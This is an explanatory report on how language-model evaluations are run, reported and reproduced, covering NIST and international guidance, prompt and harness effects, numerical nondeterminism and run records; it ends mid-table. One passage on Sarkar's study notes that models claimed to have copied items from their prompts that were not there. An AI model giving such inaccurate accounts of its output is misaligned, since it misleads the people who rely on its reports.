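# Reproducibility, reporting and uncertainty in open evaluations of language models

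## How language models are evaluated and who sets the rules

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. To evaluate how well a model does arithmetic, answers medical questions or writes code, people give it a test and grade its answers. Companies print the scores in product announcements, and buyers compare them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations as a key part of AI governance, because regulators use them as evidence of what a system can do and what risks it carries.

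A score of 87% in mathematics is hard to use if readers don't know which questions the model saw, how many tries it had, or who decided that an answer was right. Since the early 2020s, research groups and government institutes have tried to fix this by publishing the software they test with, the rules they test by, or standard forms for writing up the result. These open evaluation programmes aim to let outsiders check a score and judge how far to trust it.

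### From one question to a score

A test item consists of a question, its answer and a rule for grading. For example, the question might ask how many minutes a journey lasts if a train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05, with 145 as the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of such items with a scoring method. Carro and colleagues call the person or program that writes the answers beforehand the annotator, to distinguish that job from grading what the model later writes.

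Software usually inserts the question into a prompt template, a pre-written text with a gap for the question. The template might include an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a number. Whoever runs the test also picks settings that affect how the model writes. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Reasoning effort, on models that have it, controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The software then sends the prompt to the model and stores the response.

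Suppose the correct answer is 145 minutes and the reply ends with "2 hours and 25 minutes". A scoring rule that looks for the string "145" will mark it wrong. The tester could write a rule that converts hours into minutes, or use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. A judge can handle odd wording, but it makes mistakes of its own, since language models sometimes misjudge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In July 2026 a group of government bodies issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which recommends checking a judge's grades against human grades on a representative sample.

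Models often answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a careful tester puts each item to the model several times. Each attempt is a trial. What remains is to boil the trials down to one number. With n items and k trials of each, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets item i right on trial j, and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary score is then an average of averages:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

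There are other ways to do it, and a made-up benchmark of four items with five trials each is enough to show how much they differ.

| Item | Right answers in 5 trials | Share right | Right in most trials | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train journey | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentages | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometry | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractions | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Benchmark score** | 13 of 20 | 65% | 75% | 100% |

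The same twenty answers can correctly be scored as 65%, 75% or 100%, depending on how the trials are combined. The 65% estimates how often a single answer will be right. The 75% is closer to what a user would experience by asking five times and taking the majority answer. The 100% is the pass@k score (here k is 5), which is relevant if some other check can pick out the correct attempt. The Network therefore asks evaluators to document both the metric they used and how they combined the trials.

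Any average also leaves out information. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time. That figure doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks, whose owner can fix those failures or avoid those tasks, from one that fails on different tasks each time, for which there is no such remedy.

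Together, these choices, from the items and the template to the number of trials and the averaging, make up the evaluation protocol. The evaluation harness is the software that carries out the protocol, and the run record is what the harness stores about one run. Terms vary in the original documents. The Network uses "evaluation" for what most people call a benchmark, and acknowledges the difference in a footnote. Test items are also called "samples" or "examples".

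### Who does the testing

The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the test. The developer of a model usually tests it first, with the best access to it and an interest in a high score (or a low one, if the test measures how much the model helps with cyberattacks). Third-party evaluators work outside the developer, often with less money. Governments also test models, and NIST's news list includes 2026 evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Academics run evaluations as well. Princeton University researchers put 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times to find out how consistent the models were as well as how accurate.

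Evaluators can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different results because each uses its own protocol. This is the practical case for shared rules, and it is also why it matters whether outsiders can see them.

### What "open" can mean

A programme has open code if anyone may read and run its software, and open data if anyone may see the test items and their answers. Participation is open if anyone may take part, for example by submitting a model. The rules are open if the procedure and the criteria are public. People tend to say "open" without specifying which of these they mean, and a programme can have one kind of openness without the others. For example, Inspect, a harness from the UK government, has open code, but an evaluator can use it to run a secret set of questions.

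NIST's own testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), combines open participation with closed test data. The news site Nextgov covered its launch on 27 July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, any organisation or individual that accepts the terms may take part, although the first phase has room for only a limited number of outside models. The test data are blind, meaning that participants don't see them beforehand.

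A model trained on the test items may score higher than it would on fresh questions, a problem known as contamination. The Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, which is a good argument for doing so. However, outsiders then can't look for wrong answer keys or badly worded items themselves.

Closed rules are harder to justify on those grounds. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the text. There may be security reasons for some of the secrecy, but if a developer announced a good result under such a framework, outsiders could not tell what the model had to do to get it.

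### What the programmes supply

Some programmes supply working software, including HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) from Stanford University, lm-evaluation-harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Stanford's researchers built HELM to test many models on the same scenarios and to measure other properties besides accuracy, such as robustness and bias. Each benchmark in lm-evaluation-harness has a configuration file, so different groups can run the same version of a task. Inspect separates the test items, the procedure for getting an answer and the scoring, so users can change one without changing the others.

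The Network recommends ready-made software such as Inspect or Moonshot over custom scripts, to reduce the risk of bugs and make the work easier for others to repeat. Both tools include many public benchmarks.

A harness handles the mechanics of an evaluation, but its user still has to exercise judgement. The user can pick a benchmark that has little to do with the question at hand, or try twenty templates and publish the best result. Guidance documents address these choices, and the three that follow are government documents. Other programmes supply report formats with set fields for what an evaluator should disclose, or do the testing themselves, as NIST does with AITE.

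### NIST AI 800-2

CAISI published the initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, numbered NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls the practices preliminary and asks readers which are established and which are only emerging. It also acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, though they suit organisations short of time, expertise or money.

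The draft has three parts and a glossary. The first part covers defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, the second implementing and running the evaluation, and the third analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton University comment goes through nine numbered practices, from 1.1 to 3.3. For the train question, an evaluator following practices 1.1 and 1.2 would ask what the test is for and whether sums about timetables suit that purpose. Practices 2.1 to 2.4 run from designing the protocol to tracking the runs and debugging, when the evaluator should notice that the scoring rule rejects "2 hours and 25 minutes". Practice 3.1 covers statistics and uncertainty, 3.2 the sharing of details and data, and 3.3 the wording of claims, which should include their qualifications.

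Commenters want different changes to the draft. The Princeton researchers want it to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. A reliable system, in their sense, behaves consistently, works despite small changes in its instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it does. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, they found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally, so a capability score is a poor measure of reliability. They say the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between expense and uncertainty. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol, although five trials per item cost roughly five times as much as one. That requirement seems right for an agent that acts without supervision, but less obviously so for a quick comparison of two chatbots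 on a few thousand questions.

In a joint comment, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, and 17 other civil society organisations ask NIST to write civil rights principles into the guidance as explicit requirements, and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields such as housing and lending. The guidance currently covers only how to measure things properly, and the coalition wants it to cover what evaluators must measure as well.

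NIST does not plan to publish the comments it received, though it warns that they may be subject to disclosure. The rules are public, as was the invitation to comment, but outsiders can see only some of the arguments made to the agency.

No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the evidence is a little thin. NIST's news list for the centre shows none, but it also omits the January notice. The Network's July 2026 guidance still links to the initial draft.

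In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, announced its next evaluation draft on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with a system's help than without it. The draft is numbered SP 2400-801, outside the AI 800 series, so the final version of AI 800-2 could well have a different number.

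### The International Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. The full guidance followed in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents this guidance as the Network's first best-practice document, with more to come, especially on AI agents.

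The Network explicitly builds on AI 800-2 and adopts three of NIST's principles for designing a protocol: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It often refers readers to the NIST draft for detail. It writes for a narrower audience (third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks) and gives fuller advice on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. NIST calls this performance optimisation.

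The Network's guidance covers roughly the first two parts of AI 800-2. It excludes the interpretation of results, and its advice to report uncertainty is limited to one bullet point in a section on debugging. An evaluator who followed the guidance exactly would run the test well but have little help in deciding what to claim from the results. The guidance also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how a model tends to behave.

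The two documents do not provide independent support for the same practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and says that the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the AI 800-2 draft. Endorsement by ten governments' institutes adds some weight to the advice, but much of the advice comes from one source, which is still a draft.

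### The TEVV-Athlon framework

On 7 August 2026 NIST released a draft of NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. AI 800-2 covers how to run one type of test well, whereas the newer draft helps organisations decide which tests to run on almost any type of AI system, including those that are not language models. It describes a four-stage method for producing a custom assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon". In this assessment, a set of "Events" and "Tools" yields data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

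*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A housing office that wants a chatbot to answer tenants' letters, for example, would first write down what it needs to know, such as whether the chatbot states the eviction rules correctly. Next it would decide what to measure and build the tests, and then it would run them. Finally, it would ask what the results mean for its decision, including what they leave uncertain.

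Marks, a risk consultant, likes that the framework contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass, because people soon learn to complete a checklist without finding anything out. But without a common benchmark, two offices that each build their own assessment will have trouble comparing their chatbots.

### Which rules are voluntary

All three documents are voluntary. Organisations can adopt or adapt NIST's two drafts as they see fit, and the Network offers advice. Nobody has to enter a model in AITE, follow the unpublished White House framework or use a harness.

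Voluntary practices can become more binding over time through government purchasing and formal standards. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation during federal procurement. Suppliers that want a contract may feel that the tests are mandatory. NIST is also preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it hopes standards bodies will take up, including one on AI testing. NIST expects these drafts to change.

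Europe has gone furthest in setting rules for evaluations. The Network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act, which underlies it, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't specify those protocols, and voluntary guidance is an obvious place to look for them.

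## What it takes to reproduce a result

NIST and the Network both want outsiders to be able to run a published test again and get the same result. People use several words for this and disagree about what they mean. In this report, rerunning an evaluation means carrying out its procedure again, whatever the result. A rerun is a reproduction if it follows the documented procedure with the same materials and gives a consistent result. Replication means testing the same claim with an independently designed procedure, perhaps with new questions or different software. These definitions are close to those in *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, by TAIRC, a small public-interest programme that writes about evaluation for institutions without large research budgets.

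Whether two results are "consistent" is partly a matter of judgement. If one team scores 71% on 200 questions and another scores 72%, their scores differ by two questions, and few people would call that a failed reproduction.

### A score that reproduces and a claim that doesn't

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. They reported that accuracy collapsed to near zero beyond a certain level of complexity, and concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

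In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more.

Some of these river-crossing puzzles have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) cites the condition for getting N pairs across in a boat that holds k people. A boat for two or three works only when N ≤ 2k − 1, while a boat for four or more always works. A boat for three therefore cannot get six pairs across. Another team could rerun the six-pair puzzle with the same prompts on any model, or on a perfect solver, and would get zero every time, so the score reproduces perfectly but is no evidence of how well models reason.

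Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested the claim that performance collapses as the River Crossing puzzle grows. They kept the original prompts with minor changes, used only solvable puzzles, and ran each one ten times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim did not replicate, as the model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves.

But some of the original findings held. Gemini still struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, it failed from about eight disks even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. Their River Crossing result shows that size alone isn't what makes that puzzle hard. But they had also changed the model and, for the largest puzzles, the size of the boat, so the result doesn't show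 that Apple's models would have solved the 100-pair puzzle.

### Prompts, parsers and harnesses

When two teams get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the first thing to check is whether they used the same prompt.

A few years ago, a model's benchmark score could change greatly with the format of the prompt. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining lm-evaluation-harness, compares two common ways of asking the multiple-choice science questions in the ARC Challenge benchmark. In the "cloze" style, the prompt leaves out the options, and the software checks which one the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. In the other style, named after the benchmark MMLU, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model picks a letter. Switching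 from cloze to MMLU style raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. Mistral-7B led GPT-NeoX-20B by 12 points in cloze style and by 46 in MMLU style.

GPT-NeoX's score dropped even more on the easier half of the benchmark, from 72.4% to 26.5%, when guessing among four options gives about 25%. The model evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't handle the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues note that if researchers had settled on that format earlier, they could well have decided that the model's training data was worthless.

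Results also depend on the software around the prompt. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU (HELM's, lm-evaluation-harness's and the original code) gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. Averaging is one possible source of disagreement. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, so averaging over subjects instead of questions changes the result by several percentage points.

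Standardisation has been patchy since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, looked at how four harnesses present the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Harness | Instruction for answering | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0.0 |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
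| OpenAI gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The test had only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. This suggests that prompt wording matters much less for recent reasoning models on simple tests than it did for models from 2024.

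The wording still has to fit the parser, the code that picks the answer out of the reply. Otherwise a correct answer can count as wrong, as in the train example. TAIRC's *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* warns about this. A 2024 study of 20 models found that paraphrasing the instructions could change their ranking, but later research suggested that rigid scoring had caused some of the apparent sensitivity. An evaluator who sees a score drop after a prompt change should read some replies before attributing the drop to the model.

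Agents depend even more on the surrounding software. Their harness includes a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The set of tasks can also shrink without much notice. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems.

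An LLM judge adds variation to the scores it gives. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 23 identically configured full runs of LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks for tool-using agents. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and the judge drew up a new list of key points for each task every time. An evaluator would have to grade the same answers repeatedly to measure how much each contributed to the spread.

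### Which model, and who runs it

A model's name often refers to several versions. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may come in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and other people may publish modified copies. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and the company may update it without changing the name. Some providers offer dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which make it clearer which version the evaluator requested.

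Even when two teams test the same version of a model, they may use different providers, especially if the model is open-weight. Providers can save memory and money by quantising the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits. They can also limit the context length, the amount of text the model can handle at once. The Network warns that such choices can give the same model materially different capabilities.

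Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Many of the differences came from ordinary technical faults. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty replies or cut replies off below the advertised limit. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting from the service that forwarded the requests, so the model performed the same at all three levels. These problems were more common with newer models, which people want scores for quickly.

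In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It normally resolves such errors before reporting a score, so an evaluator who did the same would see smaller gaps between providers. An evaluator who looked only at the final percentage could easily blame the model for errors caused by a busy server.

The interface also affects scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on an agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. These figures come from companies with reason to promote their interfaces, but a 23-point gap is too large to ignore when comparing results.

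Despite the many ways to go wrong, published scores can be reasonably reliable, at least on simple tests. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA scores with its own standardised runs for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores matched closely, and systematic overestimation was rare. This is encouraging, although a short multiple-choice test is about the easiest kind to reproduce.

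### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding. The same prompt often gets different replies even then, although with no deliberate randomness left the reply should always be the same.

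Computers store floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round whatever doesn't fit, so the order of addition can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. Between 1 and 2, the values BF16 can store are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart.

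- Add the small numbers first. They make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Start with 1 and add 0.0016. The sum, 1.0016, rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same answer here.

A server handles many requests together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently. The order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, so a prompt processed with 31 others may get slightly different token scores than it would alone.

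Usually this doesn't change which token is chosen, because the leading one is well ahead. Let g be its lead over the runner-up when the prompt runs alone, and let δ be the change in that lead due to batching. The choice flips if g + δ < 0, so only near-ties are at risk. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. After a flip, the model continues from a different word, and the rest of the reply can be completely different.

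In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that language models give different outputs for the same input mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". Many engineers used to blame parallel processors, which finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in that order, but the company argued that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same account. The calculation can come out identically every time for a given batch, but users can't control who else is sending requests at that moment.

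Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared the model's top token at 32,640 steps when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token differed at 62 steps, or 0.19% of the time. It never differed when they ran each text alone twice, so batching caused the changes. At all 62 steps, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall.

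A fraction of a percent sounds negligible, but replies are long. In a later test with school mathematics problems, a trained version of the model had 197 flips in roughly 30,000 steps, or about 0.66% per token, and its average reply was 119 tokens long. If flips were independent, the chance of at least one in a reply would be

1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹¹⁹ ≈ 54%

and in fact 53.8% of the 256 replies differed somewhere between the two conditions. Many of those replies may still have reached the same final answer, since this measure counts any difference in wording.

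Yuan and colleagues looked at what happens to the scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the competition mathematics benchmark AIME'24. In BF16 its accuracy had a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The finer formats did better in both experiments:

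| Number format | Bits for the fractional digits | Spread of AIME'24 accuracy (Yuan and colleagues) | Flips in 32,640 steps (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

(The flip counts come from a separate run on a different GPU, which is why FP16 has 45 flips here and not 62.)

The 9-point figure comes from a reasoning model on AIME'24, which has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Reasoning models also write very long replies, in which small differences can grow. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's spread in BF16 was 1.04 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, had a spread of 1.71 points on AIME'24.

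*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, gives a similar impression. Its developers ran ten locally hosted set-ups five times each. The average scores varied little between runs, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 49 of the 280 combinations of set-up and task changed between pass and fail at least once. An overall score can therefore be quite reproducible even when the individual results behind it are not. That is enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular task.

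People who host a model themselves can remove most of this variation. They can run it in FP32, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation, or use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which has about the same overhead. Yuan and colleagues built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Someone who tests only one text length may miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on texts of exactly 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half the steps.

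Users of hosted models have none of these options, so *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, does not claim exact reproducibility. Its developers left out the temperature setting for some reasoning models because they don't accept a temperature of zero, and marked those models' scores with an asterisk. The practical answer for such models is to run the test several times and report the variation. That is good practice for self-hosted models too, since a repeatable run still produces only one of the replies the model could plausibly have given.

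### What the run record should contain

Evaluators should record information about each of these causes. The Network asks for the model version, the provider, the exact code version, all relevant settings, and full logs of the model and any judge. The table below adds details that follow from the experiments and TAIRC's advice.

| Entry | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier and date; for open weights also the revision, file hash, quantisation and tokenizer | Different models can share a name |
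| Provider | Company, interface, date of the run, context and output limits | Providers run the same model differently |
| Prompts | Full text as sent, including the system message and anything the harness added | Wording and layout can move scores |
| Inference settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, number of trials; if self-hosted, also number format, hardware and batch size | Sampling and rounding change replies |
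| Code | Commit hash of the harness and scoring code | Parsers and averaging rules differ |
| Dataset | Version, subset used, items left out | The questions may not be the same |
| Judge | Model, version, prompt, grading criteria and settings | Judges vary too |
| Logs | Every input and output of the model and the judge | Others can grade the answers again |
| Failures | Errors, timeouts, refusals, retries and manual corrections | A technical fault can look like a wrong answer |

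A commit hash identifies one exact version of a piece of software, and a file hash identifies the exact contents of a file. The tokenizer splits text into tokens.

The last row is the easiest to neglect. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, 20 requests time out, and the model answers 144 of the other 180 correctly. Its score is 80% if the evaluator excludes the timeouts and 72% if the evaluator counts them as wrong. Either choice may be defensible, but readers need to know which one was made. Retries raise a similar issue. TAIRC points out that a program that retries until it gets a valid reply may measure the reliability of an application with retries rather than how often the model succeeds the first time.

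The list is long, and evaluators often publish much less. To decide what is essential, TAIRC suggests a "deletion test", which asks whether a reasonable reader could come to a different conclusion if an entry were left out. By this test, batch size would be essential for a result from a reasoning model on 30 questions in BF16, but probably not for a large gap between two models on 500 questions. Most of the recording is also automatic. For example, lm-evaluation-harness can save every reply and its score.

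Version numbers help readers match results to the right test. The Network recommends semantic versioning, which uses three numbers, as in Evaluation_v1.0.0. The first goes up when the design changes significantly, the second when somebody adds or adjusts something, and the third when somebody fixes a bug. Even a bug fix can affect scores. If an evaluator corrects a scoring rule that had rejected "2 hours and 25 minutes" as an answer to the train question, the version becomes 1.0.1, but some models' scores may rise. It is safest to compare results only when all three numbers match, or to grade the old answers again with the new code.

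The Network also wants evaluators to tag each log with its purpose. A debugging run checks that the software works, a development run helps the evaluator choose prompts and settings, and a final run produces the result for publication. Without tags, an outsider reading the logs can't tell whether the published score came from the only final run or the best of nine. Evaluators apply the tags themselves, so the tags are better at preventing honest confusion than at catching someone who deletes the logs of the other eight runs.

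TAIRC proposes to organise this information in three records. A run manifest describes what the evaluator ran: the system, prompts, data, software, date, number of repetitions and any departures from the plan. An evidence ledger links each published claim to the runs and sources behind it, and records the claim's limitations and who is responsible for it. A change log explains why an evaluation was rerun or revised, for example because the provider had updated the model. TAIRC argues for these records from general principles and reports no trial of them. The ledger is the most distinctive of the three, because ordinary harness logs don't link the sentences in a report to the runs they depend on.

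### When the model is no longer available

Even with a complete record of a run, nobody can repeat it once the provider has switched off the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most common models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to do so within two years. A third of the 172 papers that mentioned Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement.

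These figures depend on announced schedules, which can change, and on abstracts, which may leave out the exact version. They also miss the models that providers alter without retiring, so the true problem may be larger. (Wolfrath and colleagues used a hosted OpenAI model to do the counting, so their own study will run into the same difficulty.)

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, describes a study in which eight models repeatedly listed the rules and conditions in various prompts and were ranked by how consistent their lists were. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight models, including the two at the top of the ranking, so nobody can now run the study as Sarkar designed it.

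Sarkar had kept 293 of the raw outputs, which made many checks possible without new replies from the ranked models. Sarkar compared the outputs with the rules marked in the prompts and found that about one in five of the items that models claimed to have copied weren't there. Some models were measured in more than one round, and combining the rounds in a different but equally reasonable way changed the results for four of the eight models. Recalculating the ranking on random selections of the prompts showed that last place was secure but first place was uncertain.

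An earlier version of the study said that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, because attempts to reach them had failed. Sarkar later noticed that the study's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. Reasoning models can easily take that long to respond, and one of the 11 models in a follow-up test needed 77.7 seconds. The time limit is the most likely cause of the failures, but the provider had retired the original DeepSeek model, so Sarkar could not confirm this and could only withdraw the claim. A log of the time taken and the full error message for each attempt might have shown the cause.

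With good logs, outsiders can still check the answer key, grade the old replies by a different rule or with a different judge, look for technical failures, and redo the statistics. They can't see how the model would respond to a better prompt or confirm that it would give the same replies again. They also can't be sure that the replies came from the model named in the log, which Sarkar could not verify even while the models were running.

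Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible for years, such as support for clinical guidelines, with a copy of the weights stored alongside the paper. This keeps the model available, though small numerical differences between machines will remain. It doesn't help researchers who want to know how good a particular commercial model is. Researchers can still try to replicate a broader claim, such as that models of a certain kind fail at a certain kind of puzzle, on whatever models exist at the time.

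## What must be decided before the test

A score can be misleading if the evaluator chose the items, the prompt or the scoring rule after seeing which choice gave the best result. Saving every log and archiving the model's weights do not prevent this. Anyone who reruns the test will get the same number, because they are repeating the evaluator's choice.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on it. With every prompt, the model gets the same 50 items right and the same 10 wrong. On the other 40, the outcome depends on accidents of wording, so each prompt has an even chance of getting each item right. The evaluator has removed all randomness, so a given prompt always gets the same replies.

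A typical prompt will score 70%, but the best of the ten will score about 75% on average, because some prompts happen to suit these particular items. Others can reproduce that score exactly if the evaluator publishes the prompt, but the same prompt would score about 70% on 100 new items of the same kind.

The size of this bonus depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries and how many items there are. The table assumes the same mix of items throughout.

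| Prompts tried | Average bonus with 100 items | Average bonus with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |

Choosing which items to count after seeing the results can change which model leads. Suppose model A gets 140 of 200 items right and model B gets 144. The evaluator, who expected A to win, looks through A's wrong answers and removes ten badly worded items. If B got seven of those right, A now leads by 73.7% to 72.1%. Removing all ten may have been justified, but the evaluator never checked the items A got right for bad wording.

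*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) lists other ways to make a system look better, such as reporting only the benchmarks it does well on or comparing it with rivals only when the comparison is favourable. It notes that commercial developers have a strong incentive to do this. The stakes can be high, since Anthropic, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), uses safety evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs.

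### What to fix first

The Network wants evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. Most other decisions follow from that. For example, if a railway company has to choose between two models for a chatbot that answers passengers' questions, its evaluator could write down the following before testing either model.

| Decision | What the evaluator writes down |
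|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose the model that will answer passengers' questions about journey times |
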